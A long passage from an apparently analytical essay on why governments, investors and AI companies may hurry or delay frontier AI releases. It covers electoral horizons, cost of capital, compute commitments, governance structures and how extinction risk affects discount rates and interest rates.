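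Companies have also timed their promises to fit the presidential term. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Altman told Bloomberg that month that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. The companies may have chosen these dates to please a new president, so the dates are better evidence of what the companies thought he wanted than of how far ahead he thinks.

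### What Washington did about AI in 2026

The US government increased its oversight of advanced AI models before the 2026 midterms, which does not fit a simple picture of politicians who want speed before an election. In June, five months before the vote, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

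Still, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a 30-day delay reduces a system's present value by less than 1 per cent, so even a very impatient government could accept it. The order shows that officials took some danger seriously, but not that they would accept a delay of years.

Stronger proposals would mostly take effect later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but that most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month he leaves office and two months after the next congressional elections. Members of Congress who voted for it could therefore face re-election before the industry bore most of its cost.

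The 18 months could have an electoral motive, but a new regulator also needs time to hire staff and write rules. The European Union, which has a different electoral calendar, also gave itself two years before most of its AI Act was due to apply. The 18 months are therefore weak evidence of political impatience, though they would delay the protection whatever the reason.

### When voters want caution

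The model of a four-year horizon assumes that voters want quick benefits and that the government supplies them. American voters in 2026 did not seem to fit that assumption. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly.

In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. It also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This suggests that although many people wanted caution on AI, most voters cared more about other issues.

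Voters were not necessarily looking far ahead. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), lists the AI issues on which candidates campaigned: job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters could feel all of these within a single term. People with short horizons give more weight to whatever comes first, and for a household near a new data centre, a higher electricity bill may come years before any cure for cancer. Impatient voters can therefore slow AI down for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

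Safety rules that depend on complaints about problems like high electricity bills or chatbots that harm children may miss the worst dangers. Laws that address these complaints do not by themselves make superintelligence safer, but they can create regulators and inspectors who could later take on larger risks.

A second-term president has weaker reasons to respond to voters. Trump will not face them again, yet strong legislation would still need his signature. He retains some incentive because his party's next candidate will need their votes, and evidence from governors suggests that a final term does not necessarily bring worse government.

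### China's longer horizon

Xi Jinping faces no general election. He has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler who expects to stay in power long has reason to protect the country's future output, because he will share in it, while one who fears losing power has reason to take what he can at once. On this theory, Xi, if he is secure in power, should be more careful with AI than an American president.

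Chinese plans cover longer periods than a presidential term. The country works in five-year plans, and a 2017 strategy aimed to make it the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a long-term plan can still require fast progress. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The first of those dates is also when the next party congress chooses the leadership for the following five years. No public evidence shows that the party picked the date for that reason, and Xi does not need an economic boom to win votes. The congress matters more to officials below him, who compete for promotion and usually hold a post for only a few years. The government also sets an annual growth target, which was about 5 per cent from 2023 to 2025.

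Researchers disagree about whether growth wins officials promotion. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no sign that growth had earned anyone a higher party rank at any congress since China's economic reforms began. It found that education, tax collection and connections to top leaders mattered instead. An ambitious official might therefore promote AI to please Xi, regardless of its effect on growth.

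China has also been cautious in some ways. Since 2023 its rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though they mainly control what chatbots tell people. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

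Xi's long tenure cannot easily explain why China became more cautious, because he was already secure in office when his government set targets for rapid AI adoption in 2025. The United States also tightened its control of advanced models in 2026, under a president with less than three years left. Both governments became more cautious at about the same time despite their leaders' very different horizons, which suggests that the growing power of AI systems mattered more than how long either leader expected to stay in office.

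## Investors' expectations and the cost of capital

Companies rather than governments choose most launch dates, and investors largely set the discount rate that companies use. Investors demand a yearly return, called the cost of capital. If a project earns less than that, they would have done better investing in something else equally risky, so a company run for its shareholders discounts future profits at the cost of capital.

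A common way to estimate a company's cost of capital is to add a risk premium to the interest rate on safe government debt. If safe debt pays 4 per cent, the stock market earns 5.5 percentage points more, and a company's shares swing twice as much as the market, its cost of capital is 15 per cent. AI laboratories don't publish theirs, so 15 per cent is only an illustration, but ordinary firms use similar figures. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American companies required an average return of 12.2 per cent after inflation.

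### A year's delay at 15 per cent

Suppose that launching a system today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the whole payoff comes on the day of a successful launch. Under the one-payoff rule, a year's delay is worthwhile if

(1 - new risk) × e^(-0.15) > 0.80

so safety work has to cut the risk to about 7 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a cut to 17.6 per cent is enough. The table shows how low the risk must be after a year for the delay to pay.

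| Risk if launched today | r = 3% | r = 10% | r = 15% | r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 20% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 7.1% | Never pays |
| 50% | 48.5% | 44.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |

At a 15 per cent discount rate, a year's delay reduces the present value of the payoff by 13.9 per cent. If the initial risk is lower than that, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. An investor who puts the risk at 5 per cent would therefore oppose any year-long pause.

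A one-month delay reduces the present value of the payoff by only 1.2 per cent, so the same investor should accept it if it cuts the risk from 5 to 3.8 per cent. A high cost of capital is therefore a much stronger reason against long safety programmes than against a few extra weeks of testing.

The 15 per cent in the delay rule has to be an expected return. Venture capitalists often aim for 30 per cent or more, partly because many of their companies fail, so using that figure in the rule would count some of the danger twice. An investor who would earn 30 per cent if a company survives the year, but sees a 12 per cent chance of losing everything, expects to earn about 14 per cent.

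A laboratory that loses money while it waits needs a larger fall in risk. If L is the extra loss as a share of what an immediate launch is worth, the rule becomes

(1 - new risk) × e^(-rD) > (1 - old risk) × (1 + L)

Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI could burn through $40 billion of cash in 2027 and was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the whole valuation depended on the launch and the delay added a full year of such losses, L would be 3.2 per cent, and the risk would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent, rather than to 7 per cent.

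That is an upper limit, because a paused laboratory could spend less on training and would still earn money from its existing products. The effect almost disappears for Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would lose 0.15 per cent of its $1.5 trillion valuation in a year, so the required risk only falls to 6.9 per cent.

### Harm that investors do not pay for

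The delay rule assumes that shareholders lose everything in a catastrophe and don't care about anyone else's losses. Under limited liability, a shareholder can lose the price of the shares but never owes more, whatever damage the company does.

Suppose a launch would add $300 billion to a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion if it went well, but might cause an accident that did $30 trillion of damage, roughly a year of American output. If all the damage is counted, the launch is worthwhile only if the chance of the accident is below 1 per cent. But shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so they gain on average from any launch with a risk below 17 per cent. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal scholar Steven Shavell, describes how the threat of a lawsuit gives too little reason for care when the damage exceeds what the defendant can pay.

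Diversification affects investors' tolerance for risk in two opposing ways. An investor who keeps 2 per cent of their wealth in a laboratory can bear its bankruptcy more easily than a founder whose whole fortune is in its shares. But a fund that owns part of every listed company also loses when one of them damages the others. If the accident reduced the value of other companies by $10 trillion, the fund would want the laboratory to launch only if the risk was below 2.5 per cent.

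In theory, big index funds should ask AI companies to be careful, but they hold few votes in companies that founders control. The value of their portfolios also wouldn't reflect most of the harm from an AI accident, because the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of American-held shares, and people who are killed lose much more than their investments.

Extinction is a special case because investors would die too, and no asset would pay out afterwards. Selling a reckless laboratory's shares and buying a careful one's therefore gives no financial protection against it. One investor's purchase also doesn't noticeably change the danger. So someone who is frightened of AI can sensibly buy shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory's share price need not fall even if many investors share that fear.

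Investors take into account smaller failures that would cost an AI company money, such as lawsuits, bans and lost customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interviewer asks what AI models "going rogue" mean for shareholders. The analyst treats the danger as real, but advises investors to watch whether safeguards could slow releases or limit revenue.

### Compute commitments and debt

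Investors' expectations affect a laboratory partly through contracts it signs years in advance. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public in the United States. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk", referring to the company's commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The two totals presumably cover different sets of contracts.

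Both are large compared with the company's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. At that pace, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). If the $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, the company would owe $80 billion a year, which is more than four times that rate of spending and more than its present revenue.

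Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute in anticipation of growth that has not happened yet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time, and that the commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. A laboratory in this position has a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

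Anthropic does not have to release them next month, though. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before its public share sale, which raised about $79 billion more before fees. On the ten-year assumption, that cash could cover the gap between the compute bill and revenue for over four years even if Anthropic lost half its revenue, leaving other costs aside. A pause of several months therefore looks affordable, although the commitments make a permanent slowdown very expensive.

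OpenAI has less financial flexibility than Anthropic. According to GeekWire, it has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and has added $100 billion to an earlier $38 billion contract with Amazon. These commitments alone total $388 billion, about 11 times the $35 billion of revenue that OpenAI expects in 2026. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

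Debt commits a company to payments on fixed dates. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. At that point, nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. A company owes lease payments whether or not it has launched anything. Lenders insist on punctual payment, but they are less willing to take risks than shareholders are, because they earn nothing extra from a large success.

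SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. Its *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced a $40 billion bridge facility. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with other funding. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* describes such loans as the initial source of funds. An investor with a 20-year horizon can still need good news from OpenAI within a year or two if it has to refinance.

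### Funding with deadlines

Some of OpenAI's funding came with a deadline. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if it did not become a for-profit company within two years. That December, Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

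More money depended on the next deadline. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its profit-sharing arrangements by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October, and SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) recorded the final payment of SoftBank's own share on 26 December.

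At a 15 per cent discount rate, a one-month delay in receiving $30 billion costs about $370 million. OpenAI would have lost access to $20 billion if it had missed SoftBank's deadline. Deadlines like this can make a patient company hurry as the date approaches, but they have little effect before that or afterwards.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. It could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but would have to buy them if OpenAI applied to list on the stock market or if a milestone was reached that the companies blacked out of the public documents. The obligation ends on 31 December 2028. GeekWire notes speculation that the secret milestone is the arrival of AGI, though Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached".

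None of the publicly known terms required OpenAI to build a more powerful model by a certain date. The known conditions of 2024 and 2025 concerned its legal structure, and the one public trigger in Amazon's deal is a stock-market listing. These terms pushed OpenAI to become a more ordinary company, which may affect its speed later, but only the undisclosed milestone could directly reward capability.

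### The stock-market plans of 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had taken the first confidential step towards a listing in June but had not settled on a date. In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026. He said that, with everything happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. He spoke after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were moving irresponsibly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window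 has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether apocalyptic fears were easier to talk about than present ones.

Later events give some support to that suspicion. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut the target to $20 billion, lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and given investors more time, because demand was weaker than it expected. It now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Both explanations can be true, but hesitant investors give a company a good commercial reason to postpone.

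A publicly listed AI laboratory has to report its results every quarter. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot while Anthropic holds back. Analysts might then judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision. Economists have long asked how much such pressure changes what companies do.

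### The evidence on corporate short-termism

Jeremy Stein gave the best-known explanation in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-run value. Investors cannot see the company's prospects directly, so they judge them from current earnings. Managers can secretly raise those earnings at the expense of later ones, for example by neglecting maintenance.

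Suppose a company can raise its earnings by $1 now by giving up $1.20 later. This leaves it 20 cents poorer, but investors value it $5 higher. A manager who gives even 4 per cent of the weight to the current share price, and the rest to long-run value, will make the trade. Investors aren't fooled, because they expect some inflation of earnings and mark down what companies report. But they would also mark down the honest earnings of a manager who stopped, who would then look worse than they were, so managers keep inflating earnings even though no one benefits.

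AI safety fits this model rather well. Investors can see release dates, test scores and revenue, but safety work is as hard for them to see as it is for voters. If a laboratory delays a release for safety reasons, investors may suspect that it has simply fallen behind.

Many financial executives say they would sacrifice some of their company's value to meet earnings targets or smooth earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 of them for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. More than three-quarters would give up some value for smoother earnings. Because "small" is imprecise, it is unclear how much value companies lose this way.

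Estimates of the cost differ widely. In a 2011 speech, *The Short Long*, Haldane and Davies of the Bank of England estimated from British and American share prices that investors discounted future cash flows by 5 to 10 percentage points a year more than they should. A laboratory with a true cost of capital of 10 per cent would then behave as if it were 15 to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, a year's delay is justified if it cuts a 20 per cent risk to 12 per cent. At 15 per cent, the delay would have to cut the risk to 7 per cent, and at 20 per cent, to 2 per cent.

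Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that American companies are too focused on the short term. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), he noted that critics had made this complaint for decades. He argued that profits should have suffered by then if the critics were right, but they were near record highs. Investors had also paid high prices for young companies without profits.

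Comparisons of public and private companies have not settled whether stock markets make companies short-termist. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. Feldman and colleagues (2021), using tax returns, found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Short-termism probably exists but is too small to show up reliably in such comparisons, and neither study measured spending to prevent harm to outsiders.

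### Patient about profit, impatient about milestones

Investment in AI seems at first to contradict the idea that investors are impatient. They have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. People who cared only about the next quarter would not own a stake in the company.

Investors who are willing to wait years for profits still care how quickly a company progresses. At a 15 per cent cost of capital, a company worth $1.25 trillion that pays no dividends has to double in value about every five years. With no profits to judge it by, investors rely on signs that profits will come, such as new models and growing sales. Suppose they think OpenAI has an even chance of becoming worth $2.5 trillion and will otherwise be worthless. If a delayed model lowers that chance to 45 per cent, the company loses $125 billion of value, about three times the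 cash it expects to burn in 2027.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz describes as "not good growth" by the company's standards, and the value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent. He thinks the fall was small only because people already knew about the problems with its models.

Investors' impatience threatens safety work more than research in general. Investors will pay for a data centre that earns nothing for five years because they can see how it leads to a better product. Delaying a product by five months to test it produces no visible milestone and postpones the next one.

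### Trusts, founders' votes and foundations

Companies can try to protect long-term decisions by giving control to people who do not profit from the share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually elaborate attempt to do this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other affected people and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

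Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share gives any right to profits. People who bought shares in November own about 5 per cent of Anthropic and have an even smaller share of the votes.

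The founders would be easy to outvote without the special share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of the company. The special share lets the founders ignore a falling share price without fearing a takeover or dismissal by ordinary shareholders.

The structure therefore allows patience, but only if the founders want to be patient. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. Employees own shares as well, and Anthropic will need more money from investors, so the share price still matters to the people in control.

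OpenAI chose a different structure in its October 2025 reorganisation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business, which is now also a public benefit corporation. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares at the time. Under conditions agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and directors deciding safety questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

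On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, because it removes the 15 per cent from the decision. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, and OpenAI's history shows how formal control can fail. In November 2023 its non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return, which came within five days.

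Google's case suggests that freedom from investor pressure is not enough to make a company slow down. Google pays for most of its AI from its own profits, and its two founders hold about half of the shareholder votes, yet it releases new models about as quickly as its rivals.

### The statement against Anthropic

On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven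 Pinker, and by 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Anthropic's S-1 gives the critics some support. Mowshowitz reads self-improving AI as the core of the company's business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without this technology. He also finds that the filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to attract buyers, so its tone may be a poor guide to what the founders believe, but investors have now bought shares in a company with that plan.

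Anthropic argues that stopping alone would achieve little because less careful laboratories would take the lead. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it also argued that some safety research is possible only on the most advanced models, so a safety-minded company needs to build them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

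This is a serious argument, but it would be stronger if only Anthropic could make it. As Jones observed, every laboratory that thinks it is safer than its competitors can reason the same way. The argument is also about rivals rather than investors. Shareholders did not outvote the founders on pausing and now cannot, so if Anthropic launches too early, investors' impatience will at most partly excuse it.

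## How expecting catastrophe or abundance changes impatience

Investors use the interest rate on safe debt as the baseline for the returns they demand, and that rate depends partly on what people expect to happen. People have less reason to save for 2050 if they think AI may soon kill everyone, or if they think it will make everyone rich. By encouraging these expectations, the race to build AI can add to the impatience that drives it.

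### A danger works like a discount rate

A yearly chance of catastrophe raises the discount rate just as a yearly chance of dying does. The reasoning comes from Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). With a hazard rate h and pure time preference rho, a benefit t years away has a weight of

e^(-ht) × e^(-rho × t) = e^(-(rho + h)t)

so the two rates add up. Someone with a pure time preference of 1 per cent who sees a 5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe discounts at 6 per cent. A benefit ten years away then counts for 55 per cent as much as the same benefit today, instead of 90 per cent.

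The same thing can happen to an AI laboratory. Under the one-payoff rule, a laboratory that discounts at 1 per cent would wait up to 11.8 years to cut its launch risk from 20 to 10 per cent. If it believes its rivals' work carries a 5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, it would wait no more than two. By hurrying, it adds to the danger its rivals see and gives them a reason to hurry too.

Danger from the laboratory's own systems gives it no such reason for haste, because it could remove that danger by stopping.

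Insurance can offset the impatience caused by the risk of an ordinary death. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, which builds on Yaari's model, assumes that people can buy annuities at fair prices. An annuity pays savers extra for as long as they live, using money left by those who die early, which makes up for the chance of dying before they can spend their savings. Extinction would kill the insurer along with all the savers, so nobody can offer the same protection against it.

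### Whether people who expect to die save less

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews the evidence that a higher risk of death reduces saving. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock.

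Huntington's disease reduces life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

There is much less evidence about dangers that everyone shares. Across 19 OECD countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where people thought nuclear war more likely. Using a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, Russett and Slemrod also found that people who feared nuclear war less tended to save more. Both results are correlations, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could use their savings. None of this research concerns AI, but the studies of individuals make the basic mechanism believable.

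### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risk of one's own death with the risk that everyone dies. A selfish person has no reason to treat the two differently. If the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent for one's own death and 0.1 per cent for extinction, together they add 1.6 percentage points to the discount rate. If the extinction risk rises to 5 per cent, they add 6.5 points.

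Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can largely ignore their own death when discounting the future, because in a family of constant size a birth makes up for each death. But extinction ends the family, so they still discount fully for that risk. The same bad news raises this person's extra discounting from 0.1 to 5 points. Concern for grandchildren usually makes people more patient, but it does not reduce the impatience that comes from expecting extinction.

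The effect also depends on how impatient people already are. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at about 33 per cent a year on average, whereas models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. Adding 5 percentage points would double the lower rate but raise the higher one only to about 38 per cent.

Paradoxically, a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a measure such as a pause in AI development would work. People can then approve the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

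Suppose each year of humanity's survival is worth one unit and pure time preference is 1 per cent a year. With a constant extinction hazard h, the whole future is worth 1/(0.01 + h) units. The table shows how much different safety measures would add to that value.

| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 1 point | Gain from halving it | Gain from ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
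| 2% | 33 | 17 | 17 | 67 |
| 5% | 17 | 3.3 | 12 | 83 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 8 | 91 |

When the danger is greater, a measure that ends it is worth more, but a measure that only reduces it is worth less, because people expect the remaining danger to kill them anyway. This is discouraging for a single laboratory, whose safety work removes only its own part of the danger and leaves the part its rivals create.

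The timing of the danger also has to be uncertain. In the same model, people who know the exact date of extinction treat it as a time horizon and discount the years before it no more than usual.

Greater danger can also fail to slow a race for a reason unrelated to impatience. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers who would both suffer if either caused a catastrophe. If one is certain to launch when the other waits, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever launches, then the developer that waits gives up the prize and still faces the same risk. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters neither developer, whatever their discount rates. The argument is weaker if waiting leaves time to make the launch safer.

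### How much safety is worth to an impatient planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption a planner would give up every year, for ever, to remove the danger from AI. These figures assume log utility and AI growth of 30 per cent a year:

| Discount rate | Share given up to prevent certain extinction in 100 years | Share given up to prevent a 10% risk of extinction at launch |
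|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost everything | 98% |
| 3% | 92% | 87% |
| 5% | 27% | 81% |

A constant danger from another source also adds to the discount rate here. If a planner with a 3 per cent rate learns of an unrelated 2 per cent yearly hazard, the rate rises to 5 per cent. The planner would then give up 27 per cent of consumption, down from 92 per cent, to prevent extinction a century from now, but would still give up 81 per cent to prevent the risk at launch. Impatience can therefore explain the neglect of distant dangers much better than the neglect of risks from an AI launch a few years away.

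With growth of 30 per cent a year, giving up 87 per cent of consumption means reaching each level of wealth about seven years later, though the first few years would still be grim.

With gamma at 2, the same planner accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below about one in 100,000. This figure deserves little trust, because the calculation in effect assumes that people already consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, so further growth would barely benefit them. The results with log utility are more robust, since using Jones's value for a year of life lowers the 87 per cent only to 80 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, does not depend on the extreme figure.

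### The interest-rate test

If expectations about AI make people impatient, interest rates should show it. People who expect to be rich have little need to save, and people who expect to be dead have no use for savings. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. Chow and colleagues build a test on the Ramsey rule, with the hazard of extinction included:

real interest rate = pure time preference + hazard rate + gamma × growth rate

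The real rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. With pure time preference at 1 per cent and gamma at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. If growth stayed at 1 per cent but people expected a 5 per cent chance of extinction each year, the real rate would be 7 per cent.

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using survey data from 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other factors matter more. The forecasts were also far below 30 per cent, so the data provide little evidence about how rates would respond to growth that fast.

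In their original post on the idea, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth raises interest rates only if it makes extra money less valuable. If AI brings new kinds of goods that people badly want, as in Trammell's example of a society that has only horses, saving is still worthwhile however rich people become. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and another for people who care only about their consumption relative to other people's. Fear of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

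The 31 per cent figure also overstates the test's sensitivity, because it applies only if investors are certain of explosive growth. They might instead see a 20 per cent chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. That would make the bond worth 20 per cent less, but would raise its yield only slightly because the loss is spread over 30 years.

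| Chance of extinction or abundance before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low long-term interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI nearly certain, but weak evidence that they put its probability below one in five.

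Real rates in 2026 were far below 31 per cent. In an interview recorded in March, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), one of the economists behind the test discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. In August, Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) concluded from the experience of the 1990s that real rates were lower than a lasting productivity boom would imply.

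The underlying real interest rate has risen since the pandemic, after falling for decades. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve officials about how AI will affect it. News about AI does not seem to explain the recent rise.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked directly for the effect of AI news by examining US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To check whether any movement could be chance, they compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

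Yields fell, although the simple theory predicts that they should rise on news that brings transformative AI closer. Yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13.

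The sample is small, and leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes the result for the 17 releases statistically insignificant. But the falls also appear in inflation-protected bonds and remain when the analysis controls for other economic news.

Taken literally, the simple theory implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors responded to a series of ever more capable models by expecting slower growth, or by deciding that extinction or unlimited abundance had become so much less likely.

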